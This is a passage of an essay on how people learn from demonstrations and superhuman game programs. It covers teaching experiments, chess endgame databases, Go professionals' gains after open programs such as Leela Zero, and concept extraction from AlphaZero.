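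But suppose the student knows that the teacher never shows a game that the program loses. A program with the four-minus rule loses the opponent-first game if the opponent plays well, so a teacher of that rule can show only the program-first game, while a teacher of the multiple-of-four rule can show either. If the teacher picks at random among the available games, the program-first game appears every time under the four-minus rule and half the time under the multiple-of-four rule. A student who sees that game therefore lowers the probability of the multiple-of-four rule to 1/3. A teacher with α at 1 who expects this reaction would show the program-first game only a quarter of the time when teaching the multiple-of-four rule, which lowers the student's probability to 1/5. Further rounds of this reasoning give 1/7, then 1/9, and so on towards zero.

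The game on the board still fits both rules. The student has learned from what the teacher did not show, because a helpful teacher would have used the other game if the rule were "leave a multiple of four".

This inference is powerful when a teacher chose the game and bad otherwise. If the student found the same game in a program's archive, where the program happened to move first, the correct probability would still be one half. A student who treats a program's games as lessons can become very confident of the wrong rule.

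Shafto and colleagues tested the theory with 73 students and a game about rectangles. Students in the role of teacher saw a rectangle on a board and marked points to help someone else find it. The computer labelled each point as inside or outside the rectangle. When teachers marked two points, 87 per cent of those inside the rectangle were at the corners, after an adjustment for area. Of the points outside, 97 per cent were close to the boundary, after the same kind of adjustment.

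Other students had to guess the rectangle from labelled points. Those who believed a teacher had chosen two inside points tended to draw a rectangle with the points in its corners, while those who had picked the points themselves did not. A computer had actually generated the teacher's points, so the students' belief about where the points came from changed their guesses.

### Showing compared with doing

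Marking points on a rectangle is still quite different from playing moves. Ho and colleagues studied a closer case, in which people took a series of actions to reach a goal. They used nearly the same formula for the teacher, but simplified it by assuming that the demonstrator imagines an observer who thinks the demonstrator is only doing the task.

In the first experiment, 60 people recruited online (one was later excluded) moved across a grid with three possible goals. One group was told where the reward was and earned a bonus for reaching it. The other group's bonus depended on how well a partner who did not know the reward's location would do after seeing their moves.

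Reaching the goal revealed its location, but the route could reveal it sooner. For one goal, a participant could go right and then up, or up and then right. Going right first also looked like the start of a route to a different goal, so going up first was more informative. Ho and colleagues counted these informative routes over three trials for each of two goals. On average, people who were showing took them in 1.82 of the three trials, compared with 1.05 for people who were only doing the task.

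For the third goal, the model predicted no difference, but the demonstrators changed direction more often on the way. Ho and colleagues suggest that the demonstrators were trying to signal that they were heading straight for the goal. People may have ways of signalling that the model doesn't capture.

The second experiment, also with 60 people (two excluded), was about rules that would carry over to a new situation. The route to the goal crossed orange, purple and cyan tiles, and each colour was either safe or took away two points. White tiles were always safe. People in the showing group knew which colours were safe, and that somebody would watch them and then have to cross a different grid.

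People who were only doing the task took efficient routes. Those who were demonstrating it to an observer walked over several safe colours, stayed on coloured tiles when they could have used white ones, and moved back and forth where two safe colours met. On average, they returned to an already visited tile 1.38 times, against 0.10 times for the other group. These moves showed the observer which colours were safe, though they would look like poor play to anyone judging them by efficiency. The two groups won about the same total reward.

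Ho and colleagues then gave both sets of routes to a standard program for inverse reinforcement learning, which does not account for a teacher's intentions. The program recovered the true rewards better from the showing routes. Ho and colleagues did not measure how much human observers learned, so the experiments are stronger evidence about how people demonstrate than about how well their demonstrations work.

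Players lost no points by taking a detour in the tile game, but in Go, a move made only to show an onlooker something gives the opponent a free turn. A player who wants to win therefore can't show much during the game, and such moves don't help a program that maximises its chance of winning. In a review, nobody's result is at stake, so the teacher can play a losing move on purpose and then take it back.

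### What a game record leaves out

Berge-Becker retells a story about Liu Zhongfu, an eleventh-century professional who played White against a local opponent before a crowd in what is now Hangzhou. After 100 stones, the opponent declared that Black was certain to win, but Liu won about 20 stones later. He promised to go home and never seek fame through Go again if anyone in the audience could identify the move that had decided the game. Nobody could, so he pointed to a move that had become useful 20 moves after he played it.

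The story may have been embellished in retelling, but the spectators' difficulty is believable. They had seen the complete record of the game, which does not distinguish decisive moves from routine ones. Liu picked out a decisive move for them. A teacher reviewing a student's game also chooses which move to point out to suit that student.

Students also have to realise that a move is meant as a lesson. Shafto and colleagues describe an experiment by Topál and others with 10-month-old infants, in which an adult repeatedly hid a toy under one container while calling the child's name and looking back and forth between the child and the container. When the adult then hid the toy under a second container, in full view, the infants often kept searching under the first. They made this mistake much less often when the adult had left out these signals. The infants seem to have taken the signals to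 mean that they were learning something general about where the toy belonged. Such signals give an example more weight, so a teacher who uses them with a badly chosen example can mislead a student more than a record of the moves alone would.

Finally, a teacher who shares no language with the student can't ask what a move was for, but can test what the student learned by setting up a new position and handing over the stones. After the ladder lesson, a student who has learned only "play the net" will pass any test in which the net works. To catch that misunderstanding, the teacher needs a position where the net fails, the path to the far corner is clear, and only the ladder captures the stone. If the student plays the net anyway, the teacher can let the white stone escape and start again from there.

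## A chess expert tries to learn from a perfect endgame database

A teacher who tests a student on a new position has to know the right answer, and in most Go or chess positions nobody knows it for certain. Chess endings with only a few pieces left are an exception. An endgame database lists every possible position with a given set of pieces, such as king and queen against king and rook, and records who wins each one and how long the win takes. It always gives the correct move, but without an explanation. Chess experts have tried to learn from such databases since the late 1970s, with mixed results.

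### Working backwards from the end

The take-away game with 21 counters is small enough to show the method, which gives each pile a number that counts the turns left. A player who faces an empty pile has already lost, so a pile of 0 gets a zero. The player to move can win at once from a pile of 1, 2 or 3, so those piles get a one. Every move from a pile of 4 leads to a pile marked one, so the opponent wins on the next turn and 4 gets a two. Piles of 5, 6 and 7 can each become 4 and get a three, 8 gets a four, and so on up to 21, which gets an eleven. The player to move wins if the number is odd and loses if it is even.

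Ken Thompson, the Bell Labs programmer behind the Unix operating system, did the same for queen against rook. *How God plays chess* (Friedel, 2018) retells his account. The program generated all 1.9 million positions with those four pieces and marked every checkmate with a zero. It then took back one move from each checkmate to find the positions where a player can mate at once, and marked those with a one. A position got a two if every legal move led to a position already marked, and the program continued in this way until it had processed every position. That took half a day on a Bell Labs mainframe. More than 1.7 million positions received a number, and the highest was 61, so the side with the queen never needs more than 31 moves to give mate or win the rook.

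To play from the table, a program looks up the position after each legal move. The winning side picks the quickest win and the losing side picks the slowest loss.

The program chose its move because the position after it had a lower number than the position after any other winning move. That explanation is complete and perfectly faithful, but it teaches a student nothing about chess. If the student asks why the move is good, the answer is a proof that may run through a large part of the table. In take-away, someone who reads down the table will notice that every fourth pile is a loss and can replace the proof with that rule. The table for queen against rook may or may not contain a rule that a person could use, and it gives no indication of where to look for one.

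Van Emden and Vellino compare this kind of play with the Chinese Room, a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and gives sensible written answers in Chinese by following instructions for handling the symbols. Searle concluded that correct answers are not enough to show understanding, and van Emden and Vellino think this is true of chess endings.

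### Playing the queen against the database

Masters had assumed they could win with queen against rook, and Michie (1985) says they could ordinarily count on doing so against any opponent. Thompson's program, playing the rook, made whichever move delayed defeat the longest.

The American grandmaster Walter Browne played the side with the queen in one of the two positions that need the full 31 moves. A player can claim a draw once each side has made 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, so Browne had 19 moves to spare. In *Browne v Belle*, an annotated post on both of Browne's games, DavidMMIX writes that the first stopped after 45 moves, when Browne conceded that he could not win in time. Browne won the second, in 1978. Its last 16 moves repeat a single device, *zugzwang*, in which a player would be safe if allowed to pass but must make a move that spoils the position.

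The database only replied to Browne's moves and never showed him how to win, so every line he saw followed from a move he had wanted to play. The Go student who chose White's escapes from the net had the same advantage. But the program did not indicate which of Browne's moves had wasted time, and he had to work that out himself.

Other strong players had the same trouble. Anatoly Karpov and Garry Kasparov tried together in the press room of a tournament in Brussels and failed, although Friedel admits the attempt was hurried. Friedel also challenged Peter Leko, a 14-year-old who was staying at his house. Leko was sure he could win, but he failed. At breakfast he announced that he had found the strategy while lying in bed in the dark, and he then played flawlessly and beat the computer. This is one story about a very gifted boy, but it fits Browne's experience. In both cases, a strong player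 worked out the ending after a few failures against a perfect defence and some time to think about them.

### Roycroft and the two bishops

John Roycroft, a British endgame specialist who edited and published the quarterly *EG*, wanted a harder test. He worked with the artificial intelligence researcher Donald Michie at the Turing Institute in Glasgow. In *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement*, Michie and Hayes-Michie (1988) write that the project aimed to find out how a machine could teach experts a subject too complex for any of them to master unaided.

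In a test against an earlier database, Roycroft had played the won positions of king and rook against king and knight without error. For the new experiment he chose king and two bishops against king and knight. His chapter, *Expert Against Oracle* (1988), calls this ending almost undocumented and very difficult. Experts had assumed that it was usually a draw. The defender could aim for a fortress that Kling and Horwitz published in 1851, with the knight next to a corner square and the king beside it.

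At Roycroft's suggestion, Thompson computed the database, which covers about 250 million positions. *EG* published the result in 1983. The fortress does not hold, and the bishops win from nearly every position, but the win can take 66 moves without a capture. Under the 50-move rule at the time, a player could therefore make every move correctly and still have to accept a draw.

The magazine also printed one winning line of maximum length, which Roycroft divided into five phases.

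| Phase | Length in moves | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 12 | White frees a king or bishop that starts out restrained |
| 2 | About 14 | Black slowly gives up the centre and sets up the fortress |
| 3 | About 8 | White reaches one of only four positions that drive the black king out for good |
| 4 | Over 20 | Black tries repeatedly to rebuild the fortress and fails |
| 5 | About 12 | Black loses the knight |

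In three of these phases, a player has something to aim for. Phase 3, for example, has four target positions that a student could memorize. Phase 4 is the longest, and no textbook covered it. Roycroft described it as having moments of "excruciating slowness and mystery". He summarized where the black king ends up, at the edge of the board near a corner, but a player in the middle of the phase could not use this summary to choose the next move.

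Roycroft then prepared for a contest against the database, with minimal further access to it. He called it an oracle because it could show with certainty whether any move he made kept the win and how much time the move lost. According to Michie and Hayes-Michie, he could not master the whole ending but achieved at least partial mastery.

Roycroft knew more about endings than almost anyone, so his failure to master this one suggests that a few optimal lines are not enough. It is much weaker evidence about what he could have learned if he had been able to consult the database as he studied. In a letter written for the next experiment, he reported that *EG* was now publishing detailed descriptions of how to win the ending, and that these came from "prolonged interaction" with the database, but he did not say whether he could now beat the database himself.

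How much a player learns this way depends on the questions they ask. Roycroft could ask what happened after a different bishop move because he had some idea of which ones a good player would consider. A beginner with access to the same 250 million answers would have had few good questions to ask.

### Thirteen experts and one line

The next experiment involved no interaction with the database. It used queen against two bishops, another ending in which Thompson's database had contradicted the books, this time by showing wins for the queen that took up to 71 moves. In 1988 the researchers sent one 71-move winning line to 13 chess masters, analysts and endgame specialists, including the grandmasters Pal Benko, John Nunn, Jon Speelman and Jan Timman. They enclosed Roycroft's five phases for the earlier ending as a model and asked the experts to describe the main features of the play in their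 own words.

Three replied, all anonymously. Michie and Hayes-Michie thought the problem's complexity had awed the rest, though some may not have had time to annotate 71 moves.

One of the three found no phases. Another saw three phases: White frees the king in 10 moves, squeezes the black pieces from both sides for 33, and spends the last 28 driving them towards a corner. The third, who wrote the longest reply, put the breaks at moves 5, 24 and 60. In this account, any good player could manage the first 24 moves but might well fail between then and move 60.

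Experts can reasonably divide the same play more or less finely, but these two did not agree on a single break. Even the writer of the longest reply had doubts, saying that people "'invent' phases and short manoeuvres, but are they really there?"

The phases do not describe how the database chose its moves. It looked up a number 71 times, without following a plan at any point. This hardly matters to a player who wants to win the ending, because an invented phase is useful if someone who follows it wins. The same respondent made this point, saying that players need an organised procedure, not the shortest solution, and that teachers will devise patterns for them, "real or imaginary".

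The expert who found no phases ended by asking how White wins if the black king goes to c2 on move 33 or 34. The line doesn't show how, because Black's king did not go there. A strong reader who had followed all 71 moves was therefore left with a tempting move that nobody had refuted.

The longest reply drew on extra notes, which gave alternative moves for both sides at each turn and their results. It could therefore include the fact that at move 44 every queen move except one particular check would let Black reach a drawn position. White avoids this danger in the line itself, so a reader can't see it from the moves alone.

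In the notes, the respondent also compared a position with a slightly changed version of it. In the original arrangement of the five pieces, White wins if Black has to move but only draws if White has to move. The respondent knew that no other position in the ending had this property. Shifting all the pieces one file to the left gave another position that White wins with Black to move, so White had to be winning there with White to move as well. The respondent inferred from this that Black's defensive set-up works only in one place on the board, and perhaps in a few positions that lead to it, a conclusion that no principal variation could have supported, however long.

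Only one of the three replies was well informed, so the comparison is weak, and that respondent may have been the best analyst anyway. Even with the notes, the respondent could not see how a player would find the manoeuvres in the right order, suspected that no such pattern existed, and asked for more examples.

### Necessary moves and fast moves

John Nunn, who was on the list of 13, later wrote three books based on Thompson's databases, between 1992 and 1995. *Chess endgame news* (Haworth, 2019) reports that they cover more than twenty endings. Nunn used the databases to check games and published studies, to find new patterns and zugzwangs, and to simplify the theory of each ending enough for players to use it at the board. He therefore chose positions that players had misplayed or were likely to meet, and positions where the database showed that the result depended on a single move or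 on whose turn it was. The longest win in the database often meets neither of these criteria.

Two positions with king and pawn against king, which Haworth lists among the difficult cases, show why the choice matters. In the first, White has a king on d1 and a pawn on c3 against a king on f8. Moving the white king to c2 wins, but moving it to d2 only draws. From c2 the king can advance to face the black king with one square between them, forcing Black to give way. In the second, White has a king on c4 and a pawn on b2 against a king on c8. The database ranks b5 first, but b4 and c5 also win, though more slowly.

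An optimal line presents both moves in the same way, so a student who sees the king go to c2 and later to b5 can't tell that one of these moves decided the game and the other saved a little time. In *Secrets of Rook Endings* (1992) and the books that followed, Nunn uses an exclamation mark to mean that no other move would have kept the win or the draw. A reader can skim the unmarked moves and stop at the marked ones to ask what goes wrong after the alternatives.

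Optimal moves have other faults as teaching examples. A database minimises the number of moves, and the quickest win may switch between plans in a way nobody can remember, while a win ten moves longer follows one simple idea. Browne had 19 moves to spare for a slower win. The defence in an optimal line is also the one that lasts longest against perfect play, which is not necessarily the one a human attacker finds hardest or a human defender would choose.

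In drawn positions, such a database gives no guidance beyond avoiding a loss. Thompson told Friedel that his program would sometimes give up its queen for a rook in a drawn position, because the result stayed the same. A human player would keep the queen and wait for the opponent to make a mistake. Copying the program there would be a bad habit, even though its move preserved the draw.

### Getting instructions out of a database

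Nunn did the distilling by hand. Michie wanted machines to teach people what the machines had learned, and he hoped that a program could do much of the distilling. Michie and Hayes-Michie describe an early attempt called CIGOL. Its first chess task, far simpler than Roycroft's ending, was to learn when a position with king and rook against king is illegal, for instance because the two kings stand next to each other.

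In a sample session, the user entered two illegal positions. In the first, the white king was on c4 and the black king on d5. In the second, they were on c5 and d6. The rook was on h1 in both. CIGOL generated a candidate rule that any position with the rook on h1 and the kings on those two files was illegal, and the user rejected it. The program then generated a new relation that held between 4 and 5 and between 5 and 6, which the user named "adjacent" when prompted.

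The program had found something a person could recognise, but a person had to reject the bad idea and name the good one. At that stage, its concept of "adjacent" covered only those two pairs of numbers.

In *Deriving Concepts and Strategies from Chess Tablebases* (2010), Matej Guid, Martin Možina, Aleksander Sadikov and Ivan Bratko used a similar division of labour on the real ending of king, bishop and knight against a lone king. "Tablebase" is another name for an endgame database. In this ending, the attacker can force mate only in a corner of the bishop's colour, and even strong players sometimes fail to do so.

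The method, argument-based machine learning, starts with a program that learns rules from example positions. When the rules fail on a position, the program prompts a chess expert to explain why a particular plan is right there. The expert answers in ordinary chess terms, and the program learns new rules that must be consistent with the answer. If the explanation is too broad, the program can search for a position that contradicts it and prompt the expert again. The expert therefore only has to explain the cases that cause trouble, rather than write down everything about the ending in advance, which experts find very hard. Checking a plan against the database shows whether it brings mate closer.

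The resulting instructions are an ordered list of goals. The player gives mate if possible, and otherwise pursues the first achievable goal on the list, such as confining the enemy king near the correct corner, keeping it away from the wrong one, or bringing the attacking pieces closer. A short search finds moves that achieve the goal. These moves often take longer to win than the database's.

A list like this supplies much of what people given the 71-move line were missing. If the opponent makes an unexpected move, a student can look for the first goal on the list that still applies, whereas the optimal line alone gives no next move. The goals also describe real structure in the play, at least when a program chose its moves to reach them.

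Guid and colleagues had chess teachers assess the instructions, and the teachers considered them suitable for teaching. Their opinion is useful, but it doesn't show how many students could mate with bishop and knight afterwards, or whether they would have done worse with optimal lines. The teachers were also judging goals expressed in words, many of which a human expert had helped to supply. A teacher who shared no language with the student could play out a game that pursues the goals one at a time. The student would probably find this easier to understand than the fastest win, but would still have to guess each goal.

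## Professional Go players before and after they could see the program's lines

No table of perfect play exists for a full Go board, so the professionals who watched AlphaGo play Lee Sedol in March 2016 could not look up whether its moves were right. Move 37 of the second game was especially hard to judge. AlphaGo placed a black stone on the fifth line from the edge, pressing on a white stone from above. Professionals would normally have considered that one line too high, because it lets the opponent take solid territory underneath.

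*AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (Dean, 2026) recounts that the commentators agreed almost unanimously that no human would play AlphaGo's move. DeepMind's engineers looked into the program and estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play there. Lee took more than 12 minutes to reply and went on to lose.

The engineers' number describes human habits, so it explains why Move 37 surprised people but not what it accomplished. To work that out, professionals had the game record, which contains one reply to the move and one continuation. A player who suspected that the move depended on another black stone nearby could not remove that stone and see whether AlphaGo would still play the move. *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2021) describes professionals discussing among themselves what AlphaGo had intended and how it would have continued, with no way to check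 their guesses.

Around the start of 2017, an improved version of AlphaGo won 60 online games against strong players, and in May DeepMind published 50 games that AlphaGo had played against itself. These gave professionals more moves to study, but nobody had chosen the games to teach anything, and AlphaGo remained unavailable.

### What open programs added

Leela Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaGo's successor AlphaGo Zero, came out on 25 October 2017. A player can set up any position in a program like this and get the kind of analysis that KataGo displays.

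A player puzzled by Move 37 can now restore the position, play the move, give White a different reply from Lee's and see how Black continues. The player can also try Black's stone one line lower, or shift a stone elsewhere on the board, and see whether the program chooses a different move. In the terms of the take-away game, professionals have gone from watching some of a player's games to sampling its policy in any position they choose, though they still cannot see the inner process.

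Shin and colleagues used the two dates to study how people learn from a program. After AlphaGo's victory, professionals could see a superhuman program's moves. After Leela Zero's release, they could also see what the paper calls its "reasoning processes", meaning the candidate moves, winning chances and continuations that the search outputs to the screen. A displayed line may or may not be the program's real reason for a move.

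### Measuring 1.36 million moves

The data came from games between Korean professionals from January 2014 to March 2020 and included 1,357,523 moves. For each one, Shin and colleagues had Leela Zero choose its own move in the same position. They then calculated what they call the Human-AI Gap:

$$\Delta_k = V\big(S_{k+1}(a_k^{\text{AI}})\big) - V\big(S_{k+1}(a_k^{\text{human}})\big)$$

*S*<sub>k+1</sub>(*a*) is the position after move *a*, and *V* is Leela Zero's estimate of the player's chance of winning from there. The gap is zero if the human chose the program's move. In the KataGo position where White should play Q5, a professional who played elsewhere would have a gap of about seven percentage points.

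The average gap was 3.52 percentage points. The median was 1.68, so a minority of moves with large losses raised the average. A quarter of all moves lost more than 4.51 percentage points.

Shin and colleagues then plotted the average gap for each player's first ten moves, next ten, and so on, in three periods. Between AlphaGo's victory and the release of Leela Zero, the gap was barely smaller than before. After Leela Zero's release it shrank clearly, but only for each player's first 50 moves. From move 51 to move 140, professionals played about as far below the program's standard as they had in 2014. Each player makes 108 moves in an average game, so the improvement covers nearly half of the game.

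Shin and colleagues suggest that middle-game positions are too complex, and vary too much between games, for players to learn much from the program's moves there. The measure may also hide some improvement. A mistake that loses two points of territory can greatly reduce a player's chance of winning in an even game but barely change it in a game that is already decided. If better openings kept more games close, the same later mistakes would have reduced the chance of winning by more, so an unchanged gap could mean that players were making fewer mistakes.

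Another weakness is that Leela Zero, which scored the moves, was also one of the programs professionals were studying. A player who copied the opening it rated highest got a perfect score, even where another strong program would have rated a different one higher. Strong programs probably identify most of the same serious mistakes, so this may explain some of the fall but is unlikely to explain all of it.

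### Players in military service

Shin and colleagues used South Korea's military service to check that the programs were responsible. Men there serve for 18 to 24 months before the age of 29. Professionals in service mostly stay on base, can enter at most one tournament a month, and have neither the time nor the computer to study with a program.

The researchers compared players who had no access to programs for at least six months because of their service with players who were not serving. They fitted the same equation to each group:

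$$\Delta_{it} = \alpha_i + \tau_t + \varepsilon_{it}$$

Δ<sub>it</sub> is player *i*'s average gap in month *t*, over the first 50 moves of each game. The term α<sub>i</sub> allows for lasting differences between players, τ<sub>t</sub> is the effect of that month shared by all players in the group, and ε<sub>it</sub> is the remaining error. For players with access, most monthly effects were not significant before Leela Zero but were significant afterwards, as the gap fell. For players in service, the effect was significant in only one month, April 2018.

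The lack of clear improvement in the second group is weak evidence on its own, because these professionals played so few games that their monthly averages must be noisy and could easily have hidden a real improvement. Shin and colleagues report that a direct comparison of the changes in the two groups supports their finding. But a professional on a military base also goes without daily practice, strong opponents and conversations with colleagues about new ideas. The comparison suggests that something in a professional's ordinary life after 2017 improved openings, and the programs are a likely cause, but it cannot show which part of a program's output helped.

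### Did the lines make the difference?

Shin and colleagues conclude that professionals learned from the program's reasoning and not from its "mere actions". But several conditions besides players' access to the lines changed between the two periods, so the comparison alone doesn't establish this.

One difference was the number of examples. For most of 2016, professionals had little more than the five games against Lee, which contain roughly 500 moves by AlphaGo, whereas an open program could produce that many in an afternoon. Moves alone might have helped professionals if they had seen enough of them.

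The essayist Henrik Karlsson prefers an explanation of this kind. In notes to a blog post about the Go data, he writes that he is not sure he believes the account based on visible reasoning. Go players in online forums who used Lizzie, an interface for Leela Zero, seemed to him to pay little attention to the lines and to look mainly for moves where the winning chance suddenly dropped, so that they could work on their worst mistakes. Karlsson suggests that open programs may have helped by giving players so many examples that they could bypass reasoning. On this view, the explainable rules of thumb that professionals used to simplify the game had been holding them back.

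One reader, a self-described mid-level dan amateur, replied that forum users, mostly beginners and casual players, are a poor guide to how professionals study. The reader pointed to Michael Redmond, a 9-dan professional who analyses games in online broadcasts and often explores the program's alternatives in depth, relating them to similar positions he knows.

The reader also explained why a move without its lines is so hard to learn from. Suppose a program recommends a move, X, but the student thinks the opponent has a strong reply, Y. In the program's line, the opponent makes a concession with Z instead. The student can infer that Y probably fails, but not why. So the student plays X and Y on the board, lets the program continue, and sees that Y fails because of one particular stone. The student can then look for that stone in similar positions.

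This is close to what the teacher did in the ladder lesson, except that the student has to supply the tempting reply. The principal variation alone would not have answered the question because it left out Y. The reader added that the method works only for players strong enough to judge the answers they get.

The reader saw no conflict with Karlsson's idea, since working through many such lines could itself train a player's pattern recognition. This seems right, but it makes the original claim harder to test. If players benefit from lines that answer their own questions, being able to ask may matter as much as the lines. A book of Leela Zero's principal variations, printed in 2017, might have helped them much less.

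Players could also have improved by memorising openings. This would explain why their play improved only in the first half of the game, since later positions are too varied to memorise. Karlsson cites a calculation by Shin and others that moves a player could have memorised from the program accounted for about 40 per cent of the improvement. The other 60 per cent came from better moves that differed from the program's choice. This is evidence that memorisation wasn't the whole explanation, though a player might also have memorised the program's second choice.

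An improvement in 2018 could also be partly a delayed effect of moves that professionals first saw in 2016. Nineteen months passed between AlphaGo's victory and the release of Leela Zero, and professionals may have needed most of that time to try out AlphaGo's moves, lose some games with them and work out when they were good.

Leela Zero's release date is also a rough marker. The program started from random play in late 2017 and learned on volunteers' computers, so it took months to become strong. An improvement in professionals' play within the first few weeks could hardly have come from its lines.

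DeepMind released its AlphaGo teaching tool in December 2017, less than two months after Leela Zero came out. The tool showed AlphaGo's winning chances and preferred continuations for thousands of opening sequences, but users could not enter their own positions. Its effect would have appeared in the same part of the game and at nearly the same time as Leela Zero's, so monthly averages cannot separate the two. If the tool contributed to the improvement, this would support the view that lines help, and would suggest that players can benefit from them without entering their own positions.

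### An earlier starting date

Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, date access earlier, from the February 2017 release of Leela, an older program whose creator later started Leela Zero. They describe Leela as far superior to the best professional.

If they are right, professionals had an open program, Leela, for eight of the 19 months in which, according to Shin and colleagues, players had only AlphaGo's moves. That would weaken the claim that seeing the program's lines made the difference, because players could already see lines for part of that period and hardly improved. Perhaps few professionals used Leela at first, or it was not yet strong enough to teach them much.

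Choi and colleagues analysed 749,190 moves by 1,241 professionals in 24,973 major games from 2015 to 2019. This is exactly 30 moves per game, so the figures must cover only part of each game, probably the opening. Before Leela became available in February 2017, professionals' moves were on average 2.47 percentage points worse than the program's best. Afterwards the average gap fell by about 0.756 points, or 30.5 per cent. The improvement could have started later than February 2017, because even if it all came in 2018 and 2019, the average gap for the whole period after Leela would still have been smaller than before.

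Players improved mainly by avoiding bad moves. They made fewer errors, which Choi and colleagues define as moves that reduced the chance of winning by at least 10 percentage points, and their worst mistake in a game became smaller. Players at every level improved, but younger players improved more than older ones, and the weakest players improved most.

Choi and colleagues can explain this without the program's lines. In their view, a program can show whether a choice was good or poor without explaining why, and a person who checks their choices against it often enough will adjust. AlphaGo's published games gave professionals no such feedback on their own moves, but Leela and Leela Zero gave it for every move, as a number. This fits Karlsson's forum users, who looked first at the drops in winning chance.

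Practice against a program can help players even if its moves are not superhuman. Choi and colleagues cite research by Gaessler and Piezunka on early chess computers, which reached Western European players from 1977 and Soviet players from 1989. These computers were weaker than the best humans, but they helped less skilled players who had few training opportunities, apparently because they could stand in for human opponents.

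A more direct test would show some professionals only the program's best move and its winning chance, show others the continuation as well, and then test both groups on new positions. A third group could also ask the program about replies of their own. Neither study could make this comparison, because an open program supplied all of this information at once.

Writers also disagree about how much professionals improved. Karlsson at first wrote that the weakest professionals had become stronger than the best players before AlphaGo. He corrected this after the writer Gwern pointed out that he had mistaken the uncertainty around an average for the range of players' strength. TuesdayBornWhale, a blogger and competitive Go player who regularly studies with programs, concluded in *Can superhuman AI help us improve?* (2025) that the data in a later paper by Shin and others show only a minimal effect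 on human performance.

### What professionals say they have learned

By 2026, professionals had studied with open programs for most of a decade. In February 2026, the reporter Michelle Kim interviewed several of them for *MIT Technology Review*. *A decade after AlphaGo AI trained Go players are all thinking alike* (Griffin, 2026) contains the same quotations, and *Article* (Matovic, 2026), a forum thread, links to the original and credits her.

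Kim Chae-young, one of the world's top female players, learned Go from her father, also a professional. When programs began to change the game, she had to give up much of what she knew, because "the intuition I had built up over the years turned out to be wrong". She says learning from a program depends less on reasoning through each move than on developing "a gut feeling, an intuition".

Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, opens KataGo every morning and follows the "blue spot" that marks its preferred move. He rearranges the stones to try to understand the choice. "I constantly think about why AI chose a move," he says. A Korean league study in 2022 found that 37.5 per cent of his moves matched the program's, compared with an average of 28.5 per cent.

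Nam Chi-hyung, a professor of Go at Myongji University, says that top players cannot yet deduce the general principles behind the programs' moves. A Korean newspaper report, Segye Ilbo's *프로기사 연구 모임 시들… ‘AI 스승’에 대국 공부*, also describes many of the moves as still hard for humans to understand exactly. In chess, researchers have tried to extract such principles from AlphaZero and teach them to grandmasters.

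Professionals played by feeling long before AlphaGo. The professional in John Fairbairn's example could just say that a move "looks good", but if a student asked why, he could lay out the sequence that explained it. If Kim Chae-young passes on a feeling she got from KataGo, she may not know which sequence to lay out. Her feeling may still be right, and may work in positions she has never studied. It goes further than copying a move, but it is not a justification she could give somebody else.

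These are players' impressions of their own learning, and people can misjudge how they learned something. Kim's account sounds much like Karlsson's idea of learning from a great many examples. Shin Jin-seo's habit of rearranging stones is closer to the reader's reply. Both could be accurate, because they describe different players.

In Seoul Shinmun's *AI·인간의 미래, ‘공존’에 달렸다… 맞설 수 없다면 ‘동행’이 답이다* (2026), Shin Jin-seo says that top players have memorised most of the blue spots, the moves a program rates best. He thinks the players who do best are those who work the moves out and make them part of their own game. Ryu Dong-wan, a 4-dan professional who trains about 30 young players, similarly warns in Kyunghyang Shinmun's *류동완 4단이 말하는 ‘AI 시대 한국 바둑의 미래’* that students who rely on a program before learning the basics may only be able to solve familiar problems.

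A match in July 2026 gave some idea of how useful both kinds of knowledge are. Shin Jin-seo played three games against KataGo with a two-stone handicap, which gave him a head start of about 18 points. In the second game, KataGo began one of the long corner sequences that professionals have learned from programs. Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match* reports that he followed it for more than 50 moves without an error, by which time a quarter of the board was settled. He won that game by 4.5 points.

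In the first game, KataGo's second move approached a corner from an unusual distance. Son reports in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo* that Shin later thought the move might have been a mistake worth about a point. But it made his month of preparation "useless", and he never got to play the game he had planned. Knowing the best moves, even with their continuations, doesn't necessarily prepare a player for a slightly worse one. The chess expert who studied 71 moves of perfect play had a similar problem with a king move that never appeared in the line.

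Shin Jin-seo also won the third game, and with it the match. Park Jung-sang, a professional who commentated, told The Korea Times (*Humans strike back*, 2026) that even a three-stone handicap would have been difficult if humans had not spent the previous ten years learning from programs. Shin was not confident that he could consistently beat KataGo with a two-stone handicap.

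## Four grandmasters learn from AlphaZero's puzzles

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, used software to choose which positions to study, a choice that Go professionals with an open program had to make themselves. The researchers searched inside the chess program AlphaZero for ideas that human players might not have, and selected positions where its play seemed to use one of those ideas. They gave these positions as puzzles to four of the world's best grandmasters and showed them AlphaZero's moves and lines with no verbal explanation. Afterwards all four scored higher on new puzzles, although one improved by only one puzzle. The work first appeared in October 2023 as a preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023).

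Chess players had already looked for new ideas in AlphaZero's games. *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (Press and Golubev, 2026) mentions one that masters noticed, advancing the rook's pawn to h6 to restrict the enemy king. But people reading games mostly find patterns like those they already know. Schut and colleagues wanted to avoid this bias, so they started from the numbers inside the network.

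### Finding a concept by comparing two lines

For every position, each layer of AlphaZero's neural network produces a list of numbers called activations. Layer 19, one of the two layers the researchers focused on, produces 16,384 of them. Schut and colleagues represent a concept as a list of weights, one for each activation. Multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the results gives a number that measures how strongly the concept is present. Geometrically, the weights define a direction in the space of possible activations.

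Nobody told the software which positions contained a concept. It used AlphaZero's own search tree, comparing the line that the program preferred with an inferior line from the same tree, one with a lower evaluation or fewer visits. The weights *v* are the solution to

$$\min \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v^{\top} z_t^{+} \ge v^{\top} z_t^{-} \ \text{ for every } t \le T$$

Here *z*<sub>t</sub><sup>+</sup> holds the activations *t* half-moves into the preferred line, *z*<sub>t</sub><sup>−</sup> holds those at the same point in the inferior line, and *T* is the length of the lines. The condition requires the concept to be at least as strong in the preferred line as in the inferior one at every step. The optimisation minimises the sum of the weights' absolute values, which pushes most of them to zero, so the concept depends on few activations. The problem is convex, so a computer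 can reliably find the best solution.

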